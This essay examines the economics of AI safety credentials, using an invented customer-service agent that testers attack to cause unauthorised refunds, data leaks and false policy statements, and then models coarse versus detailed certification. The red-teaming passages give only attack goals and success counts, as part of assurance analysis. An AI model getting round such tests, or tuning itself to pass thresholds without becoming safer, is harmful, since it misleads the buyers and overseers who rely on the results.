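# What a single AI safety credential leaves out: the economics of pass-or-fail assurance and the alternatives

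## What an AI safety credential is and why a market for them exists

An AI safety credential is a short public result, such as a certificate, seal, grade or clean audit opinion, that outsiders can use to judge whether an AI system or its developer meets some standard of safety. It comes from assurance, in which someone other than the user gathers evidence about the system or developer and reports on it. Some credentials are binary, like the American ENERGY STAR label for efficient appliances, which a product either has or lacks. Others are graded, like LEED, a scheme for green buildings whose levels, from lowest to highest, are certified, silver, gold and platinum. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration offers both schemes as models for AI in *Market Development* (2024).

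Companies already sell AI assurance. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the British market at about 524 companies and £1 billion of gross value added in 2024, with independent third-party firms making up a fairly small portion of the total. Customers often want months of testing, document review and judgement reduced to a mark that a purchasing manager can act on in a minute.

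### From test results to a badge

Brightdesk, an invented company, sells online shops an AI agent, which is software that takes actions as well as producing text. The agent answers customers' messages and can refund up to $100 without asking a person. Unauthorised refunds are a realistic hazard. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a private firm that certifies agents, used one as the worked example in its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026.

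Shops are nervous about the agent, so Brightdesk hires a certifier, the body that assesses the product and issues the credential. The certifier's testers attack the agent 1,000 times and read Brightdesk's written policies. Too many refund attacks succeed, so Brightdesk tightens the checks on its refund tool and the testers repeat the refund attacks.

| What the testers tried to cause | Attempts | Successes, first test | Successes, retest | Criterion for a pass |
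|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unauthorised refund | 400 | 12 | 2 | At most 1% succeed |
| Disclosure of another customer's data | 300 | 3 | no retest | At most 1% succeed |
| A false statement of the shop's policy | 300 | 45 | no retest | A written complaints procedure exists |

Brightdesk passes. Its engineers have the transcript of every attempt, including the two refund attacks that still work. The certifier has the transcripts too, plus any configuration files and policies Brightdesk handed over, and writes a forty-page report. The report contains the table and a scope statement setting out which system, version, risks and period the testers did and did not examine. A careful reader would learn from the report that the testers worked only in English and that Brightdesk switched on a new store-credit tool a week after they finished. The reader would also see that the agent misstated shop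 policy in 15% of the attempts to make it do so, but passed because that row's criterion requires only a document. Documentation alone can also satisfy some of the safety and societal controls in one real scheme, as the security executive Lenny Zeltser warns buyers in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

Anyone who acts on the credential is a relying party. A large retailer might obtain the report after signing a confidentiality agreement, while a small shop sees only a badge on Brightdesk's website with the word "certified" and a date. The small shop therefore learns less about what the testers found, even though it is also less able to test the agent itself.

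An accreditor checks whether the certifier is competent to certify, and does not need to examine the agent. In January 2026, the UK Accreditation Service accredited the British Standards Institution (BSI) to certify companies to an AI standard called ISO/IEC 42001, according to the think tank CEPA. Accreditors can judge such certifiers against a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006. iTeh Standards' list of its contents includes audit planning, the choice of audit teams, audit length, and the procedures for suspending or withdrawing a certificate. An accreditor's approval of Brightdesk's certifier would therefore be evidence about the quality of the certification process, and only indirectly about the agent's refunds.

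### Four things people call certification

Brightdesk's badge came from tests of a product. Much of what goes by the name of AI certification rests on something else.

A **management-system certificate** applies to an organisation. According to ISO, ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for establishing, running and continually improving an AI management system. Auditors from private certification bodies examine whether a company has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks, documented decisions and prepared to respond to problems. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. CEPA calls the standard AI's first global trust mark, but notes that a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude.

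An **attestation report** contains an accountant's opinion on a service provider's controls. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (AICPA, 2022) explains that a SOC 2 auditor examines controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A "type 2" examination also covers whether those controls worked over a stated period. The type 2 report describes the auditor's tests and their results, and AICPA, the American accountants' institute, restricts it to readers who know the system well enough to interpret it. A shorter report, SOC 3, contains the opinion and a brief description of the system, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Vendors who advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified" are using a restricted report as a public credential, although the examination does not produce a certificate.

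A **product certificate** is based on tests of a particular system. For AIUC-1, the scheme that Zeltser reviewed, outside auditors examine the developer's policies and operational controls, while AIUC tests the agent by attacking it and issues the certificate. The auditing firm Schellman (2026) says that these tests include thousands of adversarial scenarios and are repeated every quarter. The developer chooses which agent to submit, and according to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's staff help it close gaps before the audit and testing begin. Zeltser notes that AIUC itself accredits the scheme's auditors, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 relies on separate accreditation bodies.

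**Legal conformity marking** is a declaration under a statute. By putting the CE mark on a high-risk AI system, a provider indicates that the system conforms to the EU AI Act. For seven of the eight areas in the Act's main list of high-risk uses, the European Commission's *Article 43* has the provider assess itself. Under the procedure in *Annex VI*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, the provider checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and verifies that its development process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. Only systems in the eighth area, biometrics, may need a notified body, which is an officially designated outside assessor. The amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the high-risk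 obligations but did not change this reliance on self-assessment.

Brightdesk's agent would probably fall outside the EU's high-risk list. But the company could display an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate side by side on its website, and only AIUC-1 would have required anyone to try to trick the agent. AIUC, which discloses a commercial interest in selling assurance, told the Financial Stability Board that certification ordinarily indicates that specified criteria were met, that it guarantees nothing about safety, and that the institution using an agent remains accountable for that agent.

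### The lemons problem and its repair

To explain why a developer would pay for any of this, economists usually start from George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), a paper about used cars. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) ranked it as probably the most important single contribution to its field. Sellers of used cars know more about them than buyers do, so good cars and bad ones ("lemons") must sell at the same price. At that price, the owners of good cars may prefer to keep them.

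The same argument applies to refund agents. Suppose that 100 agents are on the market, 50 careful and 50 careless. A careful agent is worth $100,000 a year to a shop and costs its developer $80,000 to supply. A careless one is worth $40,000 and costs $20,000. Developers know which kind they sell but shops do not, so shops will bid up to the average value, $70,000, for any agent. A careful developer would lose $10,000 on each sale at that price, so it leaves. Once shops realize this, the price drops to $40,000 and only careless agents remain. Each careful agent would have created $20,000 more value a year than it cost, so $1 million a year is lost. Careful developers could stay if two thirds of the agents were careful, because the average value would then be $80,000, enough to cover their costs.

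The outcome is worse in Akerlof's own example, where no cars sell even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Quality varies evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. At any price *p* below 2, owners offer only cars of quality below *p*, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2 and is worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which is less than the price. Raising the price brings in better cars, but the average car is still worth less to a buyer than the new price.

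Suppose a certifier enters the market for refund agents, charges $5,000 per test, and passes only careful agents. Certified agents sell for $100,000, and their developers make a $15,000 profit on each. Uncertified agents sell for $40,000. The market recovers $750,000 of the lost million, and the remaining $250,000 is the cost of testing.

The certifier does not have to be very accurate to keep careful developers in business. If every careful agent passes, every careless developer also applies, and a fraction *f* of the careless agents pass by mistake, then a certified agent is worth, on average, (100 + 40*f*)/(1 + *f*) thousand dollars to a shop. Provided that shops know the error rate and pay accordingly, careful developers can cover their $85,000 of costs for any *f* up to one third.

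This is the strongest argument for a simple credential. The shops in the example don't need an engineer or a forty-page report. If the certifier is accurate, a longer document would not improve their decisions, because the market contains only two kinds of agent and a pass-or-fail badge is enough to distinguish them.

### From used cars to AI

Besides certification, Akerlof's remedies included guarantees and brand names, but both seem weaker for a young AI company. A start-up's guarantee is worth no more than its ability to pay, and a brand takes years of satisfied customers to build. AI products also have an unusual number of properties that customers cannot check. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds. Outsiders can detect credence attributes only through many observations. For example, a shop would need records of thousands of conversations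 to find out whether an agent treats some groups of customers worse than others. "Potemkin" attributes stay hidden however long outsiders watch, because detecting them requires inside information, such as how thoroughly the developer tested the agent before release. A certifier can collect the observations on behalf of all customers and can examine the developer's inside information.

Certification may also change how firms behave. When buyers judge sellers by their average quality, a firm that improves shares most of the reward with its competitors, so it has little reason to improve. A certificate lets that firm collect the reward itself. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, in which certified firms were more likely to have the practices the certificate attests to, and firms with those practices had better environmental records. These are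 correlations, and they may arise because well-run firms are the ones that apply. Cihon and colleagues also attach conditions to their optimism about certification. They say assessors should return repeatedly and gather their own evidence, and failing an assessment should have consequences for the applicant.

NTIA makes the policy case for certification, arguing that it could enlarge the market for trustworthy AI by filling gaps in buyers' knowledge. It names legitimacy as a major obstacle and agrees with twenty-three state attorneys general who want transparency about how evaluators reach their results. Its comparison with ENERGY STAR deserves some caution, because energy consumption is a single quantity that a meter can record. Brightdesk's table has three rows, and there is no agreed way to weigh a wrongful refund against a leaked address.

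Certification can fail in two ways, which Cihon and colleagues describe using terms from management research. In "symbol-substance decoupling", the certificate holder does not meet the criteria. In "means-ends decoupling", the holder meets the criteria, but they do not achieve the scheme's purpose, as when a scheme meant to ensure true statements checks for a complaints procedure instead. Akerlof also worried that institutions that vouch for quality tend to be few and large, and can accumulate power with harmful effects.

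Buyers still need brevity. Schellman describes how a separate risk assessment for each deal slows corporate purchasing, and a firm comparing fifty vendors will not read fifty long reports. Even sympathetic researchers see reasons for both detail and brevity. Cihon and colleagues advised the engineers' association IEEE to issue separate marks for transparency, accountability and bias under a planned scheme, and they doubted whether a broad Danish data-ethics label could communicate its many criteria to outsiders.

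So a credential must be short to be used, but a short credential leaves out some of what the testers learned. How much of the information in Brightdesk's table is missing from its badge? Does the omission hurt the small shop, the shop's customers, or a rival developer whose agent never misstates a policy and who receives an identical badge? And once Brightdesk's engineers know which rows carry a numerical limit, do they spend the next year reducing the agent's false statements, or getting two successful refund attacks down to zero?

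## How to measure what a pass-or-fail result discards

### Five losses

A pass-or-fail result discards the **distance from the threshold**, above or below it. Testers got Brightdesk's agent to disclose another customer's data in 3 of 300 attempts, exactly the 1% limit, so with one more leak, Brightdesk would have failed. A rival whose agent leaked nothing would have received the same badge.

The badge also hides an agent's **mix of strengths and weaknesses**. Brightdesk's agent resists most refund attacks but often misstates shop policy. Suppose a rival's agent never misstates policy but gives in to 4 refund attacks out of 400. Both pass, but a shop whose customers mostly ask about return deadlines would do better with the rival's agent.

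Third, a pass-or-fail result discards the **scope** of the testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, warns of "abstraction errors", in which people treat an accurate finding about one part as if it covered the whole. Besides its public product, a developer may run internal research models, versions tuned for single customers, and in-house tools with broader permissions. An audit can be right about the public product and miss the company's riskiest system. Similarly, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm once someone connects it to software that chains many actions together.

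A pass-or-fail badge also leaves out the **strength of the evidence**, since a brief audit and a more thorough one could end in the same badge. At the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors typically spend a few weeks testing one system from outside and take the company's statements largely at face value. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a three-week evaluation that found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. One level up, auditors spend months, rerun some of the company's own tests, and can catch a company that selected only its favourable results.

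Sample size matters too. Suppose an agent truly gives in to 1.5% of refund attacks, which is over the limit, and each attack succeeds or fails independently. It would pass a 400-attempt test about 28% of the time, but a 4,000-attempt test less than 1% of the time.

Finally, a badge provides little information about the **age of the finding**. Brightdesk switched on its store-credit tool a week after the testers left. Brundage and colleagues say that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because a developer can relax a filter, enable a tool or change which model handles which requests without changing the underlying model. A shop can tell from the badge's date how long ago the test took place, but not what has changed since.

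### Counting the loss in bits

Information theory can quantify some of what a pass-or-fail result discards. Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), measured information in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand. An expected answer carries less than one bit and a surprising answer carries more. In general, a result that had probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. Entropy is the average number of bits over all possible results, so it measures how uncertain an observer is before the result arrives.

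Suppose a certifier grades refund agents on four attributes, each with five levels. There are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 possible profiles. If all of them are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 625, or about 9.3 bits, and identifying an agent's profile would take nine or ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions.

Now suppose that the certifier publishes only a pass or a fail, and that 90% of applicants pass. The average information in the result is

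0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits.

This average is an upper limit, because any mistakes by the assessors reduce what the result reveals about the product. Most of the average comes from the failures, which carry 3.3 bits each. If failures go unpublished, a buyer can't distinguish a product that failed from one whose developer never applied. A buyer who sees that a particular product passed gets only 0.15 bits, which rules out about 62 of the 625 profiles.

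| Published result | Average information (bits) | Information in a pass (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, 90% pass | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Pass or fail, 50% pass | 1 | 1 |
| Pass or fail, 10% pass | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| Full profile, 625 equally likely | 9.3 | not applicable |

A pass-or-fail credential conveys at most one bit of information on average, and only when half of applicants pass. But a pass from a scheme that rejects nine in ten applicants carries over twenty times as much information as a pass from one that accepts nine in ten, so a buyer who doesn't know a scheme's pass rate can't tell how informative its badge is. When a signal carries this little information, people may rely on what they already believed, as hiring managers did with coarser grades in Pu, Abel and Carpenter's *Grade Inflation and the Interpretation of Labor Market Signals* (2026).

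The 9.3 bits could be too high or too low an estimate of the information there is to lose. It is too high if careful developers tend to do well on everything, because many of the 625 profiles would then be rare. Shannon showed that the uncertainty about two things together equals the sum of their separate uncertainties only when they are independent. In the extreme case, where an agent's four attributes always share the same level, only five profiles are possible and the entropy falls to 2.3 bits, all of which a single grade from 1 to 5 would preserve. The estimate could be too low because the 625 profiles leave out scope, strength of evidence and age. If each of those had three equally likely values, independent of everything else, there would be 16,875 combinations and about 14 bits.

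### Why bits are not the same as value

Shannon set meaning aside, writing that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". Bits measure how far a result narrows the possibilities, not whether anyone's decision depends on that narrowing.

Suppose the quality of agents is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a certifier passes those scoring at least 0.5. Half of them pass, so the badge carries one bit of information. A shop needs quality of at least 0.5, and a bank needs at least 0.8. Every certified agent is good enough for the shop, which would gain nothing from seeing exact scores. Certified agents range from 0.5 to 1, and only the 40% of them that score at least 0.8 are good enough for the bank.

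Suppose each buyer gains $100,000 from an adequate agent and loses $100,000 from an inadequate one. The shop would break even, on average, by buying agents at random. If it buys only agents with the badge, it gains $100,000 on every purchase. The bank would lose an average of $60,000 on a random agent and $20,000 on a certified one, so it buys neither, and the badge is worth nothing to it. With exact scores, the bank could buy from the top fifth of the market and gain $100,000 each time.

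Buyers may also care about different attributes. A retailer worries about refunds and a clinic about privacy, and each needs a score of at least 0.5 on its own attribute. Suppose the two scores are independent and each varies evenly from 0 to 1. If the certifier passes agents whose average score is at least 0.5, a quarter of the certified agents are inadequate for the retailer and a different quarter are inadequate for the clinic. If the certifier instead requires 0.5 on both attributes, neither buyer gets an inadequate agent, but half of the agents that suit the retailer fail on privacy, and half of those that suit the clinic fail on refunds. Separate badges for the two attributes would tell each buyer which agents are adequate for it, using only two bits per agent, far fewer than the full scores require.

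### When a fuller signal is better for everyone

Although the value of information depends heavily on the buyer, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one signal is better than another for every buyer, using an idea now called garbling. A badge is a garbling of a report if a clerk who had only the report could produce the badge. The clerk may apply a fixed rule or add random errors. Brightdesk's badge is a garbling of its certifier's forty-page report, since the report contains the results and the criteria for passing. It would still be a garbling if the clerk issued the wrong result one time in twenty.

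We can write the clerk's work as a table of probabilities, *K*, which gives the chance of each public mark for each full result. For a clerk who makes no errors, every entry is 0 or 1. For the clerk who errs one time in twenty, the entries are 0.95 and 0.05.

Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) showed that anyone who has the fuller signal can do at least as well as with the garbled one, whatever the decision and however serious each mistake would be. This is because a buyer with the report can always work out whether the agent passed, ignore everything else, and act exactly as a buyer with only the badge would.

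The converse, which is harder to see, is that if one signal is at least as good as another for every possible decision-maker, the other must be a garbling of it. In 1951 Blackwell could prove this only for two possible states of the world, such as "safe" and "unsafe". *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof of the general equivalence and removed a restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes. A survey, *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adds a third equivalent condition, that every strategy available with the garbled signal is also available with the fuller one.

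Blackwell's theorem implies that the report behind a badge is at least as useful as the badge, but it leaves many pairs of signals unranked. Nobody can work out a privacy badge from a refund badge, or the reverse, so the retailer prefers the refund badge and the clinic prefers the privacy badge. The clinic would still choose the privacy badge over a four-level refund grade, even though the grade can carry up to two bits of information and the badge at most one. Length doesn't determine usefulness either, since a hundred pages about a company's management procedures may be less useful to a shop than a one-line result from an attack on the agent.

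Even this depends on two conditions, and there is evidence against both. The first is that reading takes no effort, but people have limited attention for labels and reports. The second is that the full signal exists regardless of what the certifier publishes, but a developer may decline to be tested if it expects its whole table of results to become public.

A badge can be valuable even to a buyer who can get the report, because reading reports costs money. Suppose reading one costs the bank $25,000 in engineers' time. A randomly chosen agent has a 20% chance of being good enough, so reading its report brings an expected gain of $20,000, which is less than the cost. For a certified agent the chance is 40% and the expected gain is $40,000. The badge was worthless to the bank as a basis for buying, but using it to choose which reports to read earns the bank an average of $15,000 per report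 read, after the cost of reading.

### Passing an easy audit or a hard one

So far, every agent has faced the same test. In practice, certifiers differ in how hard they try to break a product, and a pass doesn't reveal how hard they tried. University grades have a similar problem. In *Informative Grading Requires Cross-Course Comparability*, Gans and Kominers (2026) modelled a student's performance as rising with ability and falling with the difficulty of the course, so a high grade can reflect either an able student or an easy course. They proved that if every course uses the same performance standard for each grade, and students and courses vary enough, no scale with two or more grades can guarantee that a student with a higher grade is at least as able as one with a lower grade.

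In their simplest example, performance equals ability minus difficulty. In an audit, the agent's safety takes the place of ability, and we can set the pass mark at 0. Suppose an easy audit has difficulty 4 and a hard one has difficulty 7. An agent with safety 5 scores 1 on the easy audit and gets a badge, while an agent with safety 6 scores −1 on the hard audit and gets none. A buyer who sees only the badges would choose the less safe agent.

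Gans and Kominers show that, in the model, such reversals can occur on a scale with several grades whenever difficulty varies by more than the width of one grade band. A binary credential is more vulnerable because any difference in difficulty is enough. In the example, every agent with safety from 4 up to 7 passes the easy audit and fails the hard one, so a reversal occurs if two agents in that range differ in safety and the safer one takes the hard audit while the other takes the easy one.

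Gans and Kominers find that a badge can still be right on average if chance decides who takes which course and better performance always makes higher ability relatively more likely. But students choose their courses, and developers often choose their auditors. Gans and Kominers prove that a higher grade can be a sign of lower ability, even on average, if the most able students are concentrated strongly enough in the hardest courses. Whether this happens with AI audits depends on which developers choose the demanding ones.

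The simplest fix is to say which audit the product passed, which helps buyers who can find out how hard that audit is. They can do this by comparing the results of products that went through more than one audit. In an example from Marginal Revolution's *Grade Caps are Not a Good Solution to Grade Inflation* (2026), maths students get Bs in maths and As in political science, while political science students get As in their own subject and Cs in maths. Anyone who sees both sets of grades can infer that maths is harder. If a product scores 3 with one certifier and 1 with another, and luck plays no part, the second certifier is two points harder. A buyer can then add two points to every other score the second certifier gives. Gans and Kominers show that, without luck, this method works across a whole university if and only if shared students link all the courses, directly or through a chain of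 other courses.

However, this correction needs scores on a common scale. In a later version of the paper, *What Does A Grade Mean?*, Gans and Kominers (2026) point out that when each course sets its own cutoffs, letter grades can't distinguish a difficult course from a strict marker. A certifier that fails many agents might run more skilful attacks or tolerate fewer successful ones, and a buyer would need to know its methods and pass mark to tell which. Badges make the comparison even harder. If two certifiers each pass 90% of the agents they both assess, at least 80% of those agents hold both badges, and those agents' results don't show which audit was harder.

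## Models of why certifiers report so little

Certifiers could clear up much of this confusion by publishing the scores they already have, but many do not. ENERGY STAR requires a third party to measure a product's energy use, yet the label omits the figure. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, typically keeps exact results confidential. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, call this a puzzle, because a certifier that has already paid for the measurement saves nothing by withholding the result. The simplest models treat each product's quality as fixed, so certification affects only how much buyers learn about it.

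### Why silence should give bad products away

In a simple model, refund agents are worth anything from $0 to $100,000 a year to a shop, with every value equally likely. Each developer knows what its own agent is worth and can prove it for free, and shops pay whatever they expect an agent to be worth. If no developer published results, every agent would sell for $50,000, so developers whose agents are worth more than that would publish. The remaining agents would then be worth $25,000 on average, which gives developers whose agents are worth more than $25,000 a reason to publish too. This continues until only the developer of a worthless agent has nothing to gain from publishing.

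The sellers of the best products certify first, which lowers the average quality of the rest and pushes the next best to follow. Economists call this unravelling, and a standard reference is Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. The same mechanism drives good cars out of Akerlof's market. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, described certification as an alternative to leaving the market, and found that it "unravels from the top down".

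Unravelling stops early if proof costs money, so regulators may still need to make developers publish information. With a $10,000 certificate, developers whose agents are worth more than $60,000 apply first. The remaining agents average $30,000, so developers with agents worth more than $40,000 follow, then those above $30,000, and so on down to $20,000. A developer whose agent is worth $20,000 would keep $10,000 after paying for the certificate, the same amount shops pay for an uncertified agent. A fifth of the agents stay uncertified, and shops can't tell one worth $19,000 from a worthless one.

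Unravelling also fails if some sellers don't know their own quality. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, build on a 1985 model by Dye in which sellers with bad results stay silent and so look like sellers with no results. Tests that make mistakes may also stop unravelling, but this is less clear. *Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification* disputes an earlier argument that they do, and finds that good sellers can still be fully separated from bad ones once the model includes the buyer's decision whether to buy.

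### A certifier with no competitors

A developer's own account of its test results proves little to a shop, so in practice the developer needs a certifier, which has its own interests. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that can learn each seller's quality and chooses what to reveal to buyers. In a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still take a large share of the total gain from trade.

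Suppose the certifier charges just under $50,000 and certifies every agent worth more than nothing. Shops assume an agent without a certificate is worthless, so they pay nothing for it. A certified agent could have almost any value, so shops pay the average, $50,000. Every developer would rather pay the fee and keep a few dollars than sell for nothing. Nearly all the money goes to the certifier, and shops know no more about a certified agent than they did before the certifier arrived.

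The certifier would earn much less by reporting exact grades. As in the $10,000 example, only developers whose agents are worth at least twice the fee would apply. At the most profitable fee, $25,000, half the developers would pay, so the certifier would collect an average of $12,500 for each agent on the market. It earns four times as much with a certificate that reveals almost nothing, because nearly every developer needs one to avoid suspicion.

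Lizzeri's result covers a special case. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, point out that the market in his model would realise all the gains from trade without a certifier, so information only moves money between parties. In the earlier lemons example, careful developers leave the market unless shops can recognise them, so a certifier that identifies them creates value it can charge for. Lizzeri's certifier also has to charge the same fee whatever it finds. Stahl and Strausz show that when sellers pay and the certifier can set a different price for each certificate, it maximises its profit by offering fully informative certificates.

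Competition between certifiers can also change the outcome, and Lizzeri showed that it can lead to full revelation. The example suggests why. If a rival offers exact grades for $5,000, the developer of a $100,000 agent will switch because it can keep $95,000 instead of almost nothing. That lowers the average quality of agents with the uninformative certificate, so other developers switch too. Full revelation isn't guaranteed, though, and competition may also let developers shop around for a lenient certifier.

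### When developers choose the test

Sometimes the developer picks the test, before it knows how well its product will do. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models a seller who initially knows no more than buyers do, chooses a test in private, and then decides whether to publish the result. Every test has some chance of producing no verifiable result, so a seller with a bad result can claim to have none. DeMarzo and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who submits a paper to a journal before looking for a job. If the student doesn't mention a reply, employers can't tell whether the journal rejected the paper, is still considering it, or never received it.

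Suppose one in four tests of refund agents gives no usable result, perhaps because testing is unfinished when a shop needs to decide. If the tests give exact scores, developers will hide any score below about $33,000. Half of all agents then come without a published score. On average, the half of those with no result are worth $50,000, and the half that did badly are worth about $17,000. Shops can't tell which is which, so they pay about $33,000 for any agent without a score, and a developer whose agent scores below that does better by hiding the score.

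Suppose the test has a pass mark at $33,000 instead of reporting an exact score. Developers hide the same agents as before, so the price of an agent without a result doesn't change. An agent that passes sells for about $67,000, the average value of those above the mark. Since the developer doesn't know its agent's quality when it chooses the test, it expects to earn $50,000 with either test. If the pass-or-fail test is slightly cheaper, or more likely to give a usable result, developers will choose it. DeMarzo and colleagues therefore expect simple pass-or-fail tests to dominate when sellers choose the test.

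Developers would not choose a much harder test. If shops expected everyone to use a pass mark of $50,000, they would pay $35,000 for an agent without a published result. A developer could then switch secretly to the $33,000 mark, pass more often, and still collect $35,000 whenever it published no result. It would expect to earn about $50,800 instead of $50,000. In general, sellers end up choosing the test that gives the lowest price for an agent with no published result, which DeMarzo and colleagues call the minimum principle.

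The pass mark that sellers choose is too low for buyers. An agent that barely passes is worth the same as the average agent without a result, but shops pay twice as much for it. Prices would be more accurate if these marginal agents failed. In the example, a mark of about $58,000 brings prices closest to true values and reduces the average squared error by a fifth. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a regulator could improve on the sellers' choice by imposing a higher minimum standard. When testing costs differ between sellers, a higher standard also saves money because fewer of them take the test. A monopoly certifier would also set a higher standard than the sellers would, but it would do so to maximise revenue and would discourage some sellers from being tested.

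More reliable tests don't necessarily make a pass more impressive. If only 1% of tests gave no usable result, the developers' preferred pass mark in the example would fall to about $9,000, because having no result to show would look so suspicious that even developers of poor agents would want one. If every test gave a usable result, the pass mark could fall until passing meant nothing, as it does with Lizzeri's monopolist.

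The model also has encouraging results. Sellers prefer accurate tests to noisy ones. If sellers have some private information about their quality before choosing a test, one possible outcome is that those with good news pick harder tests to set themselves apart. Buyers benefit from this only if the badge names the test.

### When withholding detail informs the public

In these models, coarse reports suit whoever is selling the product or the certificate. The main counter-argument, from Harbaugh and Rasmusen, is that even a certifier that cares only about informing the public should withhold some of what it knows. Their certifier, which might be a non-profit, measures quality perfectly and wants buyers' estimates to be as accurate as possible, but it can't force sellers to take part. Sellers know their own quality, and applying takes each of them the same amount of time and trouble, *c*.

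If quality varies evenly from 0 to 1, buyers without certificates would guess 0.5 for every product, and their average squared error would be 1/12, or about 0.083. With exact grades, only sellers above 2*c* apply, for the same reason that developers stopped at $20,000 when a certificate cost $10,000. Buyers then know the quality of certified products exactly but still have to guess about the uncertified ones, which make up a share 2*c* of the market and whose quality has a variance of (2*c*)²/12. Multiplying the two gives an average squared error of 2*c*³/3 over the whole market.

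When certification costs 0.4, only the top fifth of sellers seek exact grades, leaving an error of 0.043. With a pass mark of 0.5, the top half seek certification, because passing raises buyers' estimate of a product from 0.25 to 0.75, a gain larger than the cost. The error falls to 0.021 because many more products are certified, even though buyers learn less about each one. When certification costs 0.2, every seller with quality above 0.4 seeks an exact grade, and the error is 0.005, compared with 0.021 under pass-or-fail. The two schemes are equally informative at a cost of about 0.31.

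Merging only the low grades leaves buyers with less error about quality than either exact grades or a single pass grade. Harbaugh and Rasmusen call this an honors scheme. If applying costs *c*, the certifier gives a plain "pass" to products with quality between *c* and 2*c* and publishes exact scores above that. When *c* is 0.2, a plain pass covers quality from 0.2 to 0.4. Buyers value a passing product at 0.3 and an uncertified one at 0.1, so the gain from passing just covers the cost of applying. Buyers can now tell middling products from the worst, and the error falls to a quarter of its level under exact grades.

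| Scheme, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Average squared error at *c* = 0.2 | Average squared error at *c* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No certificates | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Exact grades | 0.005 | 0.043 |
| Pass or fail at 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Plain pass from *c* to 2*c*, exact grades above | 0.001 | 0.011 |

Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that some coarse scheme beats exact grading for a wide range of quality distributions, as long as applying costs something. If a certifier that gives exact grades also admits sellers just below the cutoff with a plain pass, buyers learn about those sellers and lose almost no detail, because the merged band is narrow. The best scheme is always either an honors scheme or pass-or-fail. Pass-or-fail is best in narrower circumstances, for instance when poor products are more common than good ones and the application cost *c* is above about 0.41. When good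 products are more common, exact grading can attract no applicants at all. In one example this happens once *c* reaches a third, while pass-or-fail can attract applicants at up to twice that cost.

The argument supports hiding differences among mediocre products more than it supports a binary badge. It can also support several grades if buyers already expect more of some sellers than of others. A middling grade may then be worth having for an unknown start-up but not for a famous firm, and a scheme with several letter grades can be the most informative.

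A smaller average error doesn't help every buyer, either. The bank in the earlier example needs an agent of at least 0.8, so it could not rely on a pass mark of 0.5. When *c* is 0.4, exact grades certify only agents at or above 0.8, which are the ones the bank wants. The honors scheme works equally well for the bank because it also gives exact scores from 0.8 up.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only five of 174 voluntary environmental labels from OECD countries gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels did. This fits their theory, because governments that can compel firms to take part don't need to attract them with flattering grades. But five mandatory labels are too few to be strong evidence, and governments may prefer detailed labels for other reasons.

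The advice to merge low grades also holds when sellers don't know their own quality. In Asseyer and Weksler's model, a profit-maximising certifier offers a precise certificate at a fee that only some sellers pay. Sellers who get bad results can then conceal them, because buyers can't tell them apart from sellers who were never tested. A regulator that wants buyers to know as much as possible would choose a less precise certificate. In the main case, it would merge all results below a cutoff and reveal those above it exactly. The certifier would then charge a fee at which every seller buys, and unravelling would lead sellers to disclose their results. The model assumes that certification costs something, and that better products cost more to make or are worth more to their owners.

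Asseyer and Weksler note that credit ratings have about 20 steps and that only about half of US municipal bonds are rated, while the much coarser ENERGY STAR label covers 96% of the American dishwasher market. Bonds and dishwashers differ in too many ways for this to be strong evidence that coarser certification leads to wider use. More information is also not always worth its cost. In their basic model, every product sells with or without certification, so certification is a waste from society's point of view.

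### Does it matter who pays?

Developers usually pay for their own certificates. Stahl and Strausz argue that this apparent flaw has an advantage, because buyers have reason to suspect a seller who could buy a certificate but doesn't. When buyers pay for inspections instead, they learn nothing about the product from deciding not to buy one.

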